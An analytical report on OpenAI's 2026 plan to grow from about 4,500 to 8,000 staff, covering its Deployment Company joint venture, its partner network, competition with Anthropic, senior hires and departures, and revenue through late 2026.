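In the week before the Financial Times report, Goldman Sachs researchers similarly forecast that the AI boom would bring "an increase in demand for workers with AI knowledge and associated skills", as quoted by Semafor, which noted that building data centres was also creating construction jobs. OpenAI's plan fits that forecast. But demand for some skills can rise while demand for others falls, and Goldman Sachs also estimated that AI was cutting 16,000 American jobs a month, according to the headline of a Fortune article to which Rogelberg links. At that rate, a week of losses would exceed the 3,500 jobs OpenAI plans to add.

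OpenAI planned to add 3,500 jobs, fewer than Block alone cut. That is about 2.5% of the cuts that American employers attributed to AI in the first 11 months of 2026, and some of OpenAI's new jobs were outside the United States. Scripps News' *US hiring unexpectedly stalls as employers cut 6,000 jobs in November* (2026) reported that forecasters had expected American employers to add 90,000 jobs that month. OpenAI planned to grow by about 370 people a month, or 0.4% of that forecast.

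Some of OpenAI's new jobs may depend on cuts elsewhere, because its technical ambassadors help customers get more work done per employee. To keep revenue per employee at the March level, OpenAI would need another $5.3 million a year from customers for each new job. A customer that raised the whole sum by cutting jobs costing $100,000 each would have to cut 53. This is an extreme case, since many customers pay for AI out of growth or other budgets, but it shows why hiring at an AI supplier is a poor guide to hiring at its customers.

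### The January argument against the March plan

Altman had told his January audience that OpenAI would "dramatically slow down how quickly we grow". Growth of 78% could count as slower, depending on which earlier period it is compared with. The table uses the most credible headcount for each date and shows growth as a yearly rate, because the periods differ in length.

| Period | Headcount | Net new people per month | Growth at a yearly rate |
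|---|---|---|---|
| January–November 2023 | 375 to 770 | 40 | 137% |
| November 2023–May 2024 | 770 to 1,000 | 38 | 69% |
| May 2024–May 2025 | 1,000 to 3,000 | 167 | 200% |
| May 2025–March 2026 | 3,000 to 4,500 | 150 | 63% |
| March–December 2026, planned | 4,500 to 8,000 | 370 | 109% |

The plan called for slower percentage growth than in the year to May 2025, when OpenAI tripled its staff, and somewhat slower growth than in most of 2023. It can be defended as a slowdown only by comparison with one of those periods. But OpenAI's growth had already fallen to a yearly rate of 63% when Altman spoke, and he presented the slowdown as new. Compared with the ten months before the report, the plan called for adding well over twice as many people a month and growing at a much higher percentage rate. The headcounts are rounded, but no plausible rounding error would reverse those differences.

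Nobody can test whether OpenAI would have hired even more people without AI, though Altman could say so. Tripling again would have taken it to 13,500 staff, but growing less than it might have isn't what "slow down" ordinarily means.

The March plan therefore contradicts what Altman said OpenAI would do, but not necessarily his warning about later layoffs. That warning holds only if a company's workload grows more slowly than its output per person. Between January and March, OpenAI secured $110 billion of new investment, saw Anthropic catching up among business customers and decided to concentrate on those customers. Its managers may well have concluded that there was far more work than they had thought, much of it in sales and at customers' sites, where AI saves less labour than in programming.

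Altman may also have changed his forecast. Fairlie and Wu cite him as saying in 2026 that AI had displaced fewer people than he had expected by then. If he already thought so in March, he had less reason to worry that OpenAI would soon not need the people it hired. OpenAI does not appear to have explained the change publicly, so this is a guess, and competition with Anthropic is the simpler explanation.

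The risk he described in January would be greater at 8,000 people than at 4,500. If AI doubled each employee's output after 2026, OpenAI would need twice as much work to keep all 8,000 busy. If the work grew by only 50%, it would have 2,000 more people than it needed.

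## The OpenAI Deployment Company, May 2026 onward

Five days before the Financial Times reported the hiring plan, Bloomberg's *OpenAI in Talks for $10 Billion Joint Venture With PE Firms* (2026) revealed that OpenAI was also seeking outside money to put its software into more businesses. The company was in advanced talks with TPG, Brookfield, Bain Capital and other private equity firms, which would invest about $4 billion in a joint venture valued at about $10 billion before the investment.

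Both OpenAI and the private equity firms stood to gain from the venture. According to Axios' *Private equity is partnering with Big AI* (2026), the firms owned many software companies that AI threatened and many other companies that didn't know how to use it well. OpenAI could reach these companies much faster through their owners than one at a time. A source told Axios that the venture would probably be a subsidiary majority-owned by OpenAI and staffed by forward deployed engineers. The private equity firms would be minority investors and the first customers.

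A week later, Reuters' *OpenAI sweetens private equity pitch amid enterprise turf war with Anthropic* (2026) reported that OpenAI was offering investors a guaranteed minimum return of 17.5% and early access to its newest models. Anthropic was holding similar talks with other firms but offered no guarantee.

At least two firms turned down both OpenAI and Anthropic. One was Thoma Bravo, a large buyer of software businesses, whose managing partner questioned the ventures' long-term profits and said many of the firm's companies already used AI tools. Other investors pointed out that a big private equity firm could buy from OpenAI or Anthropic directly without investing in the ventures. This is a good objection for software but a weaker one for engineers, who are scarce, although nobody has reported that investors' companies get priority when engineers are assigned.

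### How the arrangement works

OpenAI launched the OpenAI Deployment Company, or DeployCo, on 11 May 2026. In its announcement, OpenAI (2026) said that it owned a majority of DeployCo and controlled it, and that DeployCo had more than $4 billion of initial investment and 19 partners. TPG leads the group, with Advent, Bain Capital and Brookfield as co-leads. The announcement names 15 partners, including Goldman Sachs, the Spanish bank BBVA and three consulting firms. Advent's copy of the announcement, *OpenAI launches the OpenAI Deployment Company to help businesses build around intelligence*, names a sixteenth, Thrive.

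Most of the financial terms come from unnamed sources. Together with the announcement, they describe an arrangement that works like this:

1. Outside investors put in about $4 billion and receive preferred equity, which entitles them to payment before ordinary shareholders. Quartz (2026), citing the Financial Times and Reuters, reported that OpenAI would put in $500 million, with an option to add $1 billion later.
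2. OpenAI keeps super-voting shares, which carry extra votes, so it can outvote the other owners.
3. The investors get at least 17.5% a year for five years. Axios' *OpenAI launches AI consulting arm valued at $14 billion* (2026) reported that their profits also have an upper limit.
4. The investors introduce the Deployment Company to businesses they own or advise. OpenAI says its investment and consulting partners sponsor more than 2,000.
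5. Forward deployed engineers agree on a few uses for AI with the customer's managers, then build and launch the systems inside the organisation.
6. The customer pays for the engineers' work. Vinn and Hu, the reporters on the Reuters story, wrote that the venture would also take a share of revenue from products it develops and would co-own new ones.

Customers presumably pay OpenAI separately to use its models. If so, OpenAI can gain from a project even when the Deployment Company makes little profit on the engineers' work.

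In March, Axios' source had expected the private equity firms to be the first customers. That priority seems to have changed by the summer. 赵's *全力推动企业部署AI！微软之后，OpenAI成立“FDE公司”*, a Chinese summary of a Wall Street Journal report, says the Deployment Company was still choosing its first customers and would favour businesses that had worked with OpenAI for a long time. Some portfolio companies may qualify, but an investor's stake in the venture was evidently not enough to give its companies priority.

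The same summary describes how OpenAI's existing forward deployed team helped BBVA, which had spent months on a tool for analysing credit risk. An OpenAI engineer showed the bank's staff a different design, in which some AI agents check the work of others, and accuracy rose from under 60% to 80%. That is a large gain from one engineer, though people still need to check a tool that is wrong one time in five. BBVA is also an investor in the Deployment Company, so it has a stake in the company's success, and the project predates any of the company's own work.

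### The price of the guarantee

The 17.5% return is almost certainly a yearly figure, though early reports didn't specify. A total return of 17.5% over five years would be only 3.3% a year, but Reuters described the offer as well above what preferred shares typically pay.

A 17.5% annual return on $4 billion is $700 million a year, or $3.5 billion over five years. If the return compounds instead of being paid out each year, the investors' $4 billion would have to grow to about $9 billion over that period. OpenAI can afford either, since $700 million is about 3% of its annualized revenue in early 2026.

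For the Deployment Company, though, the sum is large. If it has 500 engineers, a guess based on reports that it has "hundreds", the investors' minimum return would cost $1.4 million a year per engineer, more than the $800,000 in cash and stock assumed earlier for an engineer's pay. Customers' fees would have to cover both, unless the company earned a lot from the products it co-owns. Vinn and Hu's source said OpenAI expected the venture to become profitable, but gave no date.

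According to The Next Web's *OpenAI closes The Deployment Company* (2026), OpenAI must make up the difference if the venture earns too little. The investment therefore resembles a high-interest loan, and The Next Web expected accounting and securities regulators to look into it eventually. The article also argued that investors would take a larger share of the gains than usual if the venture did very well. This is hard to reconcile with the limit on their profits that Axios reported, which would give OpenAI most of any unexpectedly large gain.

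OpenAI left the return out of its announcement, and TPG declined to discuss it, according to Private Equity Wire. The best evidence on the record comes from an investor, Brookfield Business Corporation (2026), which reported in its second-quarter results that it had closed its investment and that its preferred equity "provides an attractive contracted return". This confirms that there is a contractual return, but not that it is 17.5%.

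OpenAI had just raised $122 billion, so it probably paid so much for another $4 billion mainly to get introductions to customers. Reuters' sources said the venture could also absorb the upfront cost of sending engineers to customers, which would ease the pressure on OpenAI before a stock market listing. That can be only part of the reason, because a company normally includes a subsidiary it controls in its own accounts, so the costs would still appear there even if others had supplied the cash.

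If so, the guarantee is an odd way to do it. A private equity firm earns its minimum return even if none of its companies hires an engineer from the Deployment Company. It still has reasons to help, since it can earn more than the minimum and its companies may become more valuable. TPG said the arrangement was non-exclusive and that its companies could use other AI suppliers, so the 2,000 businesses are better described as prospects than as the "captive" customer base The Next Web called them.

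A company may find it harder to leave the venture than to decline to join it. Matt Kropp of Boston Consulting Group's AI unit told Reuters that once a company has a customised model built into its systems, switching to a competitor becomes much harder. Constellation Research's *OpenAI launches OpenAI Deployment Company, acquires Tomoro* warned that executives would see the venture as making it harder to switch, and said there was no chance that the venture's engineers would choose Anthropic's models for a customer, even where those were better.

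### Tomoro and Northslope

On the day it launched the Deployment Company, OpenAI said it had agreed to acquire Tomoro, an AI consulting and engineering firm that had worked for the supermarket chain Tesco, the airline Virgin Atlantic and the games company Supercell. The deal would bring in about 150 forward deployed engineers and deployment specialists, the Deployment Company's first.

In July the Deployment Company agreed to buy Northslope, whose founders had worked at Palantir. Axios' *OpenAI deployment arm to acquire Northslope* reported that the deal would bring the Deployment Company's total number of engineers into the hundreds. Neither side disclosed the price or how many people Northslope employed.

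The Tomoro deal has very probably closed. Slaughter and May, the law firm that advised OpenAI on British competition and foreign investment rules, writes that the acquisition "brought" the 150 people into the Deployment Company. It is less certain that the Northslope deal has closed. The Wall Street Journal treats that purchase as done, according to 赵's summary, but journalists often use "acquired" for a deal that still needs approval, as Constellation Research did with Tomoro on the first day. OpenAI does not appear to have announced that the Northslope deal closed, or to have made a third purchase by early December.

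"Hundreds" is therefore still the best public figure for the number of engineers, and it may include people who had not yet joined. OpenAI also planned to temporarily lend the Deployment Company some of its own forward deployed team, which had about 140 people in August, so adding the two numbers could count some engineers twice.

### Whether these people count toward the 8,000

No public source settles whether the Deployment Company's staff count toward the 8,000.

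There is a reasonable case for counting the Deployment Company's staff toward the 8,000. OpenAI owns most of the company and calls it both a "standalone business unit" and "an extension of OpenAI". Companies that report staff numbers to shareholders usually include employees of subsidiaries they control. Talks about the venture were also well advanced when two sources described the hiring plan to the Financial Times, so OpenAI could have allowed for the venture in its target.

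A headcount plan that OpenAI's managers wrote for their own departments might well exclude the Deployment Company's staff. Cooley's *OpenAI Forms New Joint Venture, OpenAI Deployment Company, and Acquires Tomoro*, a notice from OpenAI's lawyers, calls the company a "private-equity backed joint venture". It has its own investors and technology chief, Arnaud Fournier. Lending engineers to it makes sense only if OpenAI keeps the two staffs separate, at least for internal purposes.

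The table shows how much OpenAI would still need to grow elsewhere between 21 March and the end of the year, for several assumed sizes of the Deployment Company. These sizes exclude engineers on loan.

| Deployment Company staff counted | Share of the 3,500 | Still to add elsewhere | Net additions per day |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 3,500 | 12.3 |
| 150 (Tomoro alone) | 4% | 3,350 | 11.8 |
| 300 | 9% | 3,200 | 11.2 |
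| 500 | 14% | 3,000 | 10.5 |
| 900 | 26% | 2,600 | 9.1 |

Even if it counted 900 people from the Deployment Company, OpenAI would have to add about 280 a month elsewhere, nearly twice its pace before March. Whether it counts them could decide if a year-end total of 7,600 meets the 8,000 target, but a total of 6,000 would fall short either way.

OpenAI's own forward deployed team had grown by only 88 people by August, so counting several hundred engineers from the Deployment Company would also make it much more plausible that technical ambassadors were a significant share of the new staff.

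Counting Tomoro's 150 people toward the 8,000 would also make the target weaker evidence that AI companies create jobs. They already had work when OpenAI bought the firm, so their move adds to OpenAI's headcount but not to total employment.

### Anthropic's counterpart

Anthropic announced a similar venture a week earlier, on 4 May, with the investment firms Blackstone and Hellman & Friedman and the bank Goldman Sachs (*Building a new enterprise AI services company*, 2026). According to Small's *Anthropic Just Unveiled a $1.5 Billion AI Joint Venture* (2026), Anthropic and the two investment firms were each putting in about $300 million and Goldman Sachs $150 million. That leaves about $450 million of the $1.5 billion total for the other backers, which include Apollo, General Atlantic and Singapore's sovereign fund GIC. Axios reported that Goldman Sachs is the only investor in both Anthropic's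 venture and OpenAI's.

The company, called Ode, had roughly 160 senior engineers in August, according to Parekh (2026) in *AI*, a newsletter post about a Wall Street Journal report. Like the Deployment Company, Ode started by buying a smaller firm, in its case Fractional AI.

| | OpenAI Deployment Company | Ode |
|---|---|---|
| Initial money | more than $4 billion | about $1.5 billion |
| AI company's own contribution | $500 million, with an option on $1 billion more | about $300 million |
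| Guaranteed return | 17.5% a year | none in the March talks |
| Intended customers | organisations with complex problems, including large ones | mid-sized companies |
| Engineers in summer 2026 | hundreds | about 160 |
| Firms bought | Tomoro, Northslope (agreed) | Fractional AI |

OpenAI's venture had well over twice as much money as Ode, but it started with about 150 people in May, about the same number Ode had in August. The main shortage for both was good engineers rather than money, and the extra capital helps OpenAI mostly by letting it buy more firms that already employ them.

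The difference in terms suggests that investors were more willing to back Anthropic than OpenAI in March. Anthropic, which was quickly gaining business customers, attracted Blackstone without promising a return. OpenAI offered a guarantee, and some firms still declined. Anthropic's investors may have received other, unreported advantages, but on the known terms OpenAI offered investors more for the same kind of help.

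Ode's engineers work alongside Anthropic's own applied AI staff. In Anthropic's example, doctors at a group of medical practices lose hours each day to paperwork. The engineers would sit down with the doctors and IT staff, then build tools that fit the software they already use. OpenAI describes a very similar approach for customers of a different size.

### Consulting firms as investors, partners and rivals

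Consulting firms sell help to large companies that want to change how they work. Fortune (2026) wrote that Anthropic's venture put it in direct competition with the biggest of these firms, and OpenAI's venture does the same. Yet OpenAI already had BCG, McKinsey, Accenture and Capgemini as partners for its Frontier platform.

McKinsey and Capgemini then invested in the Deployment Company, as did Bain & Company, which was not one of the four. OpenAI did not name BCG or Accenture as investors. Investing gives a consulting firm some protection, because the firm shares in the profits if the Deployment Company takes work the firm might have won. It also creates a problem for the firm's clients, because a company that asks McKinsey which AI to buy is now asking a part-owner of an OpenAI subsidiary.

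Anthropic tried to avoid the conflict by dividing the market. It said consulting firms and systems integrators would keep leading work for the world's largest companies, while the new venture would serve community banks, regional health systems and others without the staff to do it themselves. The division may not last, since Parekh reports that Ode plans to sell far beyond companies owned by private equity firms. OpenAI did not divide the market this way. Tomoro's customers include Tesco, and BBVA is one of the largest banks in Europe, so OpenAI's engineers already work for the kind of large companies that provide most of the consultants' revenue.

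OpenAI and the consulting firms are polite in public about competing with each other. OpenAI says that "No single company can deliver every solution, in every market, for every customer." Accenture's chief AI officer, Lan Guan, said that with OpenAI's models the firm was helping clients "reinvent entire value chains—not just deploy AI", which can be read as claiming the more valuable half of the work and leaving deployment to others. BCG's Kropp was the bluntest, telling Reuters there was "a big race to lock in as much enterprise, as many desks as possible". The consulting firms depend on OpenAI for training and referrals, so their silence about the competition is poor evidence that they don't mind it.

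Their actions are more informative. Accenture completed its purchase of Faculty, a London firm that helps companies adopt AI, in the same week in March that the joint venture talks became public. In 2000 Accenture set up a similar venture with Microsoft, called Avanade, to install Microsoft's software in large organisations. Accenture eventually took control, leaving Microsoft with a minority stake. OpenAI's super-voting shares prevent a partner from taking control of the Deployment Company in the same way.

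The consultants' best argument against the Deployment Company is that they are independent and can recommend Claude to one client and ChatGPT to another, or use both. The Deployment Company's engineers can't credibly offer that, but they have direct access to the people building the next OpenAI model, which no consulting firm can match. A customer that has already chosen OpenAI may therefore prefer the Deployment Company, while one that is still deciding has good reason to start with a consultant.

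### The partner network as an alternative to hiring

In June OpenAI opened a much larger programme for outside firms, the OpenAI Partner Network, and put $150 million into it. The company described the network as a way for partners to "build, sell, and deliver AI solutions" (OpenAI, 2026). Partners move up through three tiers, Select, Advanced and Elite, based on their sales, technical skills and deployment experience. OpenAI aimed to have 300,000 certified consultants by the end of 2026.

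The target of 300,000 certified consultants is 86 times the 3,500 people OpenAI planned to add to its own staff. OpenAI would have to certify 1,500 consultants a day to reach it within 200 days of the announcement. The $150 million comes to $500 per consultant. The same money would pay 500 of OpenAI's own engineers for a year, at $300,000 each in cash.

Partners are the cheaper way to reach more customers. OpenAI's head of partnerships, Colleen Kapase, called them "the multipliers", according to Channel Dive. But a certificate shows only that someone has had some training, and many of the 300,000 may never work on an OpenAI project, so the target is a poor measure of how many customers will get working systems.

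For harder projects, OpenAI is testing a Forward Deployed Experts scheme, in which selected partner staff learn its engineers' methods and work more closely with them. IBM went further in August. *IBM consultants will deploy OpenAI services* (Greiner, 2026) reported that IBM's consulting arm would offer clients forward deployed engineers trained by OpenAI. These engineers do the job of technical ambassadors but are on IBM's payroll, so they would not appear in OpenAI's headcount under any definition.

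Kapase told CRN, in *OpenAI's New Partner Network*, that companies of 100 to 150 people that work only on AI had as much of a place in the network as large firms. Tomoro was about that size when OpenAI bought it. A small partner that does well may end up competing with the Deployment Company or being bought by it.

OpenAI also needs its own staff to manage its partners. *5 Big OpenAI Partner Executive Hires From AWS And Google Cloud* (Haranas, 2026) reports that by November the company had hired several executives from Google Cloud and Amazon's cloud business for this work, including Philip Larson, who had run Google Cloud's partner network. Another opening, OpenAI's *Partner Incentive Design & Execution Lead*, is for someone to run a fund that pays for deployments through partners. The advertisement puts the fund at more than $150 million a year. If this is the same money that OpenAI announced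 in June, it is a continuing expense rather than a single payment, and OpenAI is planning to rely on other companies' staff well beyond 2026.

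## Whether OpenAI reached 8,000: hiring and departures to December 2026

OpenAI very probably had more than 4,500 employees by early December 2026, but the published figures don't show whether it was close to 8,000. The few dated headcounts from after March are weak evidence. Job advertisements, new offices and senior appointments suggest that hiring continued, but don't show how fast.

### Headcounts published since March

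The Information, a technology news site, keeps a chart of OpenAI's senior managers that also gives the company's headcount. The headcounts from three dated versions of the chart appear below, along with the Financial Times figure and an estimate from the data vendor Unify.

| Date | Headcount | Source | Reliability |
|---|---|---|---|
| 26 November 2025 | more than 3,000 | The Information | a minimum, probably out of date |
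| 21 March 2026 | about 4,500 | Financial Times, via Fortune | fair: two unnamed people with direct knowledge |
| 26 March 2026 | roughly 4,500 | The Information | fair, but may repeat the Financial Times |
| 22 April 2026 | 2,659 | Unify | none: the same total as in July 2025 |
| 16 July 2026 | roughly 4,500 | The Information | weak: may be the March figure again |

If the July figure is accurate, OpenAI's staff did not grow in the four months after the Financial Times report. That is hard to believe, because OpenAI's forward deployed team nearly tripled between the end of 2025 and August, and the company was advertising hundreds of other jobs.

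More likely, The Information updated the names on its chart in July but not the headcount. It seems to revise that number rarely. In November 2025 the chart still gave "more than 3,000", a level OpenAI had reached by May. Fortune's figure of 3,200 in December 2025 was probably also out of date, because OpenAI would have had to add about 400 people a month over the winter to reach 4,500 by March. Encyclopedia pages that still give 4,500 are also weak evidence that growth stopped.

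A prospectus would be a much better source. A company that sells shares to the public in the United States must publish one, and it normally includes the number of employees. OpenAI's June filing is confidential. In August its finance chief, Sarah Friar, told staff that the company would list in 2027, or sooner if growth held, according to *OpenAI will go public in 2027, or sooner, its CFO says* (Dina, 2026). Altman ruled out a 2026 listing a month later. The first headcount as reliable as an audited figure may therefore not appear until after the plan's deadline.

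### The straight line to 8,000

The table shows how many staff OpenAI would have had on several dates if it had started with 4,500 on 21 March and grown at one of three steady rates. The middle row uses its growth rate before the plan, about 150 people a month.

| Net growth | 16 July | 30 September | 5 December | 31 December |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4,500 | 4,500 | 4,500 | 4,500 |
| 150 a month | 5,080 | 5,450 | 5,780 | 5,900 |
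| Straight line to 8,000 | 5,940 | 6,870 | 7,680 | 8,000 |

If OpenAI added staff at a constant rate, it would pass the halfway mark of 6,250 around 10 August. The Information's July figure is about 1,400 below that path and almost 600 below where OpenAI would have been at its earlier pace. If the figure were right, OpenAI would have stopped growing just after it adopted the plan.

A headcount somewhat below the line in summer would not have meant the plan was failing. A company needs more recruiters before it can hire faster, and a person who accepts an offer in June may not start until August. OpenAI got a new head of recruiting in June, so a good part of any increase probably came in the second half of the year.

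If OpenAI kept growing at least as fast as it did before March, and no faster than the plan required, it had between 5,800 and 7,700 employees on 5 December. The lower end is an assumption rather than a finding. The total also depends on whether OpenAI counts the staff of the OpenAI Deployment Company.

### Anthropic's 5,300 employees

Anthropic's headcount is much more certain because the company had to disclose it. Anthropic filed its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) with the US securities regulator on 26 October, before selling shares to the public. The filing listed about 5,300 staff on 30 September 2026, up from roughly 940 at the end of 2024, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Reached 5,300 Employees as Revenue per Employee Topped $6.6 Million* (2026).

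That is a net gain of 4,360 people in 21 months, or about 208 a month. It works out to annual growth of 169%, compared with the 109% OpenAI's plan required. But OpenAI was starting from a much larger base and needed to add about 370 people a month.

Anthropic may have reached that pace too. If it grew by the same percentage every month, it was adding around 420 people a month by September. Two headcounts 21 months apart can't show whether growth was that regular, but they make OpenAI's plan look achievable for a rich AI company hiring in the same labour market. If OpenAI fell far short, it would be harder to argue that no company could have hired so quickly.

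Anthropic may also have caught up with OpenAI in size. In late 2024, OpenAI had about twice as many employees as Anthropic. If OpenAI had kept growing at its old pace, it would have had 5,450 employees when Anthropic had 5,300. It would still have been 1,570 ahead if it had grown at a constant rate toward 8,000.

Anthropic's revenue per employee was much higher than a year before. *Inside Anthropic's massive — and wild — IPO prospectus* (Fried, 2026) put it at $6.6 million, close to Nvidia's $7.2 million. EconoTimes gave $1.4 million for the 12 months to September 2025. Anthropic hired very fast, but its sales grew even faster. OpenAI's sales would also need to outpace its hiring for its plan to pay off.

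The investor Paul Kedrosky estimated that the median Anthropic employee had been there for about nine months and argued that this raised questions about the company's culture (EconoTimes, *Anthropic Workforce Growth Puts Employee Tenure and Culture in Focus*, 2026). As at OpenAI in 2024, fast hiring alone would produce nearly the same number. If headcount grew steadily by 169% a year, half the staff would have joined within the last eight and a half months. The estimate does mean that many employees are new and have few experienced colleagues to train them.

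### What OpenAI was hiring for

FirstIn's *OpenAI hiring trends* (2026), a page from a job-board tracking service, counted 749 openings in 33 teams on 21 August. OpenAI's careers page listed 814 in November. The two counts may use different methods, but they give no sign that OpenAI was winding down recruitment. They are weaker evidence against a hiring freeze, because a company can stop making offers and leave its advertisements up.

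The number of openings is a poor guide to the number of hires. If OpenAI had been growing at a steady pace towards 8,000, it would still have had about 1,620 people to add on 21 August, more than twice the number of jobs advertised. It could have planned to post more jobs later, or to hire several people from one advertisement. FirstIn also counted 55 jobs that OpenAI had filled or withdrawn, but didn't say when its count began, so the figure can't be used to calculate a rate.

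FirstIn's list of the oldest openings shows how long some advertisements stay up:

| Job | Time open by August 2026 |
|---|---|
| Researcher, robustness and safety training | 3.2 years |
| Software engineer, data acquisition | 2.9 years |
| Data engineer | 2.9 years |
| Research engineer, retrieval and search | 2.4 years |
| Researcher, alignment | 2.0 years |
| Security engineer, application security | 1.9 years |

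OpenAI probably keeps these advertisements open to fill one post after another. The company had fewer than 800 employees when the oldest of them went up and at least 4,500 in 2026, so it has almost certainly hired at least one data engineer in that time. FirstIn suggests that jobs stay open for months because the standard is high, the pay is wrong or candidates keep refusing, but these reasons are less likely at OpenAI.

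That matters most for safety research, which accounts for two of the six jobs in the table. The advertisements show that OpenAI was still looking for safety researchers, but not whether it was hiring many or struggling to hire any.

Some of the planned growth was in Europe. In July OpenAI said it would more than triple its Dublin staff, to 350, in research, engineering and business operations, according to The News International's *OpenAI to expand Dublin workforce threefold as European operations grow* (2026). That implies it had fewer than 117 people there and planned to add at least 233. The London office, which Ingham reported had room for 544, could hold about 340 more people than OpenAI had in the city in April. Reaching 350 in Dublin and filling the London office would add around 580 people, or a sixth of the 3,500. OpenAI doesn't seem to have set a December deadline for either expansion,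 so some of these people may arrive in 2027 or later.

The senior appointments are easier to follow:

| Area | Appointment | Reported |
|---|---|---|
| Research | Noam Shazeer, from Google | June |
| Research | a prominent researcher from Meta's Superintelligence Labs | by June |
| AI agents | the creator of OpenClaw, a popular personal agent | by June |
| Policy | Dean Ball, to lead a new team | June |
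| Marketing | ServiceNow's global marketing chief | by June |
| Partnerships | Colleen Kapase, from Google Cloud | by June |
| Sales | Dali Rajic, from the security company Wiz | August |

Shazeer co-invented the transformer, the design behind today's language models. Ball was the architect of the Trump administration's AI Action Plan. *OpenAI hires Trump's AI architect and Google's Shazeer* (Dina, 2026) presented both appointments as preparation for a stock market listing. *OpenAI 5 Huge Hires From Google, Meta, OpenClaw And ServiceNow In 2026* (Haranas, 2026) described a push to win over the executives of large companies. Haranas's reading fits the marketing, partnership and sales appointments better, and by November OpenAI had hired more partnership managers from Google and Amazon.

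Journalists write about people who are already well known, so a list like this leaves out almost everyone OpenAI hired. It is better evidence of the kinds of people managers wanted than of how many they hired. The mix of roles is consistent with the March report, which listed sales alongside research and engineering.

### Executives who left

OpenAI changed its sales leadership while it was supposed to be expanding its sales staff. In August it hired Rajic, previously president and chief operating officer of Wiz, to replace Denise Dresser as chief revenue officer (Deccan Chronicle, *OpenAI Hires New Chief Revenue Officer After Less Than a Year*, 2026). Dresser had presented the Frontier platform to business customers in February.

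Fidji Simo and Brad Lightcap also left their posts in 2026. Simo had led the March turn away from "side quests", and Lightcap had been the main public voice of the business strategy the previous December. The three executives most closely associated with selling to companies had therefore all left those jobs before the end of the year in which OpenAI planned to nearly double its staff.

The effect on hiring is uncertain. A new sales chief often reviews the team before adding to it, which could have delayed some appointments with less than five months left. But Rajic came from a company that sells to large businesses, and may have brought in people who would not have joined otherwise. The arrival of new partnership managers suggests that business recruitment continued under the new leadership.

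OpenAI also lost technical staff. On 15 August Scott Gray, a specialist in programming graphics chips who had worked there for ten years, changed his X profile to say he was independent and formerly of OpenAI. *万亿IPO前大震荡！OpenAI三天走俩高管，十年元老改简介走人* (2026), an article from the Chinese technology outlet 新智元, described his exit and the loss of two executives in three days as a major shock before the listing.

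Even a dozen senior departures would be about 0.3% of OpenAI's 4,500 staff, so "major shock" is too strong. Losing an engineer with rare skills can hurt the company far more than that percentage suggests, but it is almost no evidence of attrition across the company. OpenAI still publishes no attrition rate, so the best available figure remains the rough estimate of a tenth or less a year.

### The price of researchers

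Researchers are probably the hardest people on the list to hire, because a handful of companies are competing for the same few. OpenAI hired Shazeer from Google and another researcher from Meta, and its rivals can hire researchers from OpenAI too.

Anthropic's accounts give an idea of the cost. *Anthropic employee wages are now costing the AI giant over $100,000* (Hale, 2026) puts it at more than $100,000 per person per month. According to EconoTimes, Anthropic spent $3.152 billion on personnel in the first half of 2026, or $525 million a month. Its average staff in that period was between about 3,200 and 4,100, depending on whether it grew by a steady percentage or a steady number of people. That makes about $130,000 to $160,000 per person per month, or $1.6 million to $1.9 million a year.

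Most of the recent increase in personnel costs was in stock, so "wages" is a misleading word for them. These costs rose by about $2.6 billion from the first half of 2025, including $1.9 billion in stock awards and $510 million in cash pay.

The yearly figure is close to the middle case of $2 million per person, including stock, in the earlier estimate for OpenAI's new staff, and well above the low case of $800,000. If OpenAI has to match Anthropic, the full-year cost of 3,500 more people will be nearer the top of the $3 billion to $7 billion range. But the average new employee at OpenAI may still cost less, because Anthropic's average includes its existing researchers as well as new salespeople, and stock expenses tend to rise with a company's valuation.

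Anthropic gained another advantage in November, when it went public. Its shares now have a market price, so a recruit with offers from both companies can see what Anthropic's is worth. OpenAI has to persuade that recruit to accept shares that are difficult to sell until it lists. This may not matter much to a salesperson paid mostly in cash, but it could be decisive for a researcher paid mainly in stock.

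### Apple's trade-secrets suit

In early July 2026, Apple filed a lawsuit accusing former employees now at OpenAI of stealing its trade secrets. Apple alleged that they did so partly by opening confidential documents after leaving Apple, The Information reported in August.

Companies in California have few ways other than trade-secret lawsuits to respond when employees join a competitor, because state law makes most noncompete agreements unenforceable. An employee may move from Apple to OpenAI and use skills learned at Apple, but may not take Apple's confidential designs or plans. To win a trade-secret lawsuit, Apple has to show that the information was secret, that it took reasonable steps to protect it and that someone obtained or used it improperly.

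The second requirement could be difficult. The Information found that one of Apple's own policies on iCloud, its online storage service, had contributed to the leaks. Lawyers for the former employees could argue that Apple left the documents accessible. That defence would be weaker for anyone who opened files they knew were off limits.

The suit is unlikely to have made much difference to the 8,000 target. A court can order people to return documents or keep them off certain projects, and that risk may make OpenAI more careful about recruiting from Apple. But Apple is only one of many employers OpenAI can hire from, and its engineers are probably more useful for OpenAI's planned hardware than for selling software to businesses.

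## The contest with Anthropic after the hiring began, April to December 2026

OpenAI's annualized revenue roughly doubled between March and the end of September 2026, then stayed flat for at least two months. Anthropic's revenue was lower than OpenAI's in the first quarter and about 70% higher in each of the next two. Hiring under the March plan can explain very little of this, mainly because most of the new staff arrived too late to affect sales.

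### OpenAI's revenue through the year

OpenAI does not publish quarterly accounts, so its 2026 figures come from memos, investor briefings and unnamed sources.

| Period | OpenAI figure | First reported by |
|---|---|---|
| Second quarter | $6.7 billion, up 18% on the first | The Wall Street Journal |
| July | annualized revenue up more than 20% in the month, business sales up 32% | Bloomberg, August |
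| Mid-August | more than $40 billion annualized | Bloomberg, August |
| End of September | about $50 billion annualized | Financial Times, October |
| Third quarter | about $10 billion, up almost 50% on the second | The Information, November |
| End of November | about $50 billion annualized, nearly 20% below target | The Wall Street Journal, December |

The July figures are among the most reliable because they come from an internal memo by OpenAI president Greg Brockman that Bloomberg obtained. 智东西's *OpenAI被曝ARR破2000亿，官宣首席营收官再换帅* (2026), a Chinese summary of Bloomberg's reporting, adds that OpenAI declined to comment on the $40 billion figure.

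The third-quarter revenue figure of $10 billion is also well supported. The Information's *OpenAI Revenue Jumps to $10 Billion in Third Quarter* cited one person familiar with the matter. *OpenAI revenue hits $10bn a quarter as its adjusted losses widen* (Dina, 2026) reports that Bloomberg then confirmed the figure with its own sources and that the Journal saw documents on the results. The figure works out to $40 billion a year, which is about right for a company whose annualized revenue passed $40 billion by mid-August and was near $50 billion at the end of September.

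Deutscher (2026), in *OpenAI reportedly raises $11B in new funding at $1.25T valuation*, wrongly reported that the $50 billion was 77% more than a year earlier. That would put annualized revenue at $28 billion in September 2025, but it was a little over $20 billion at the end of that year. Bloomberg's sources said third-quarter revenue had almost tripled from a year earlier, which is much more plausible.

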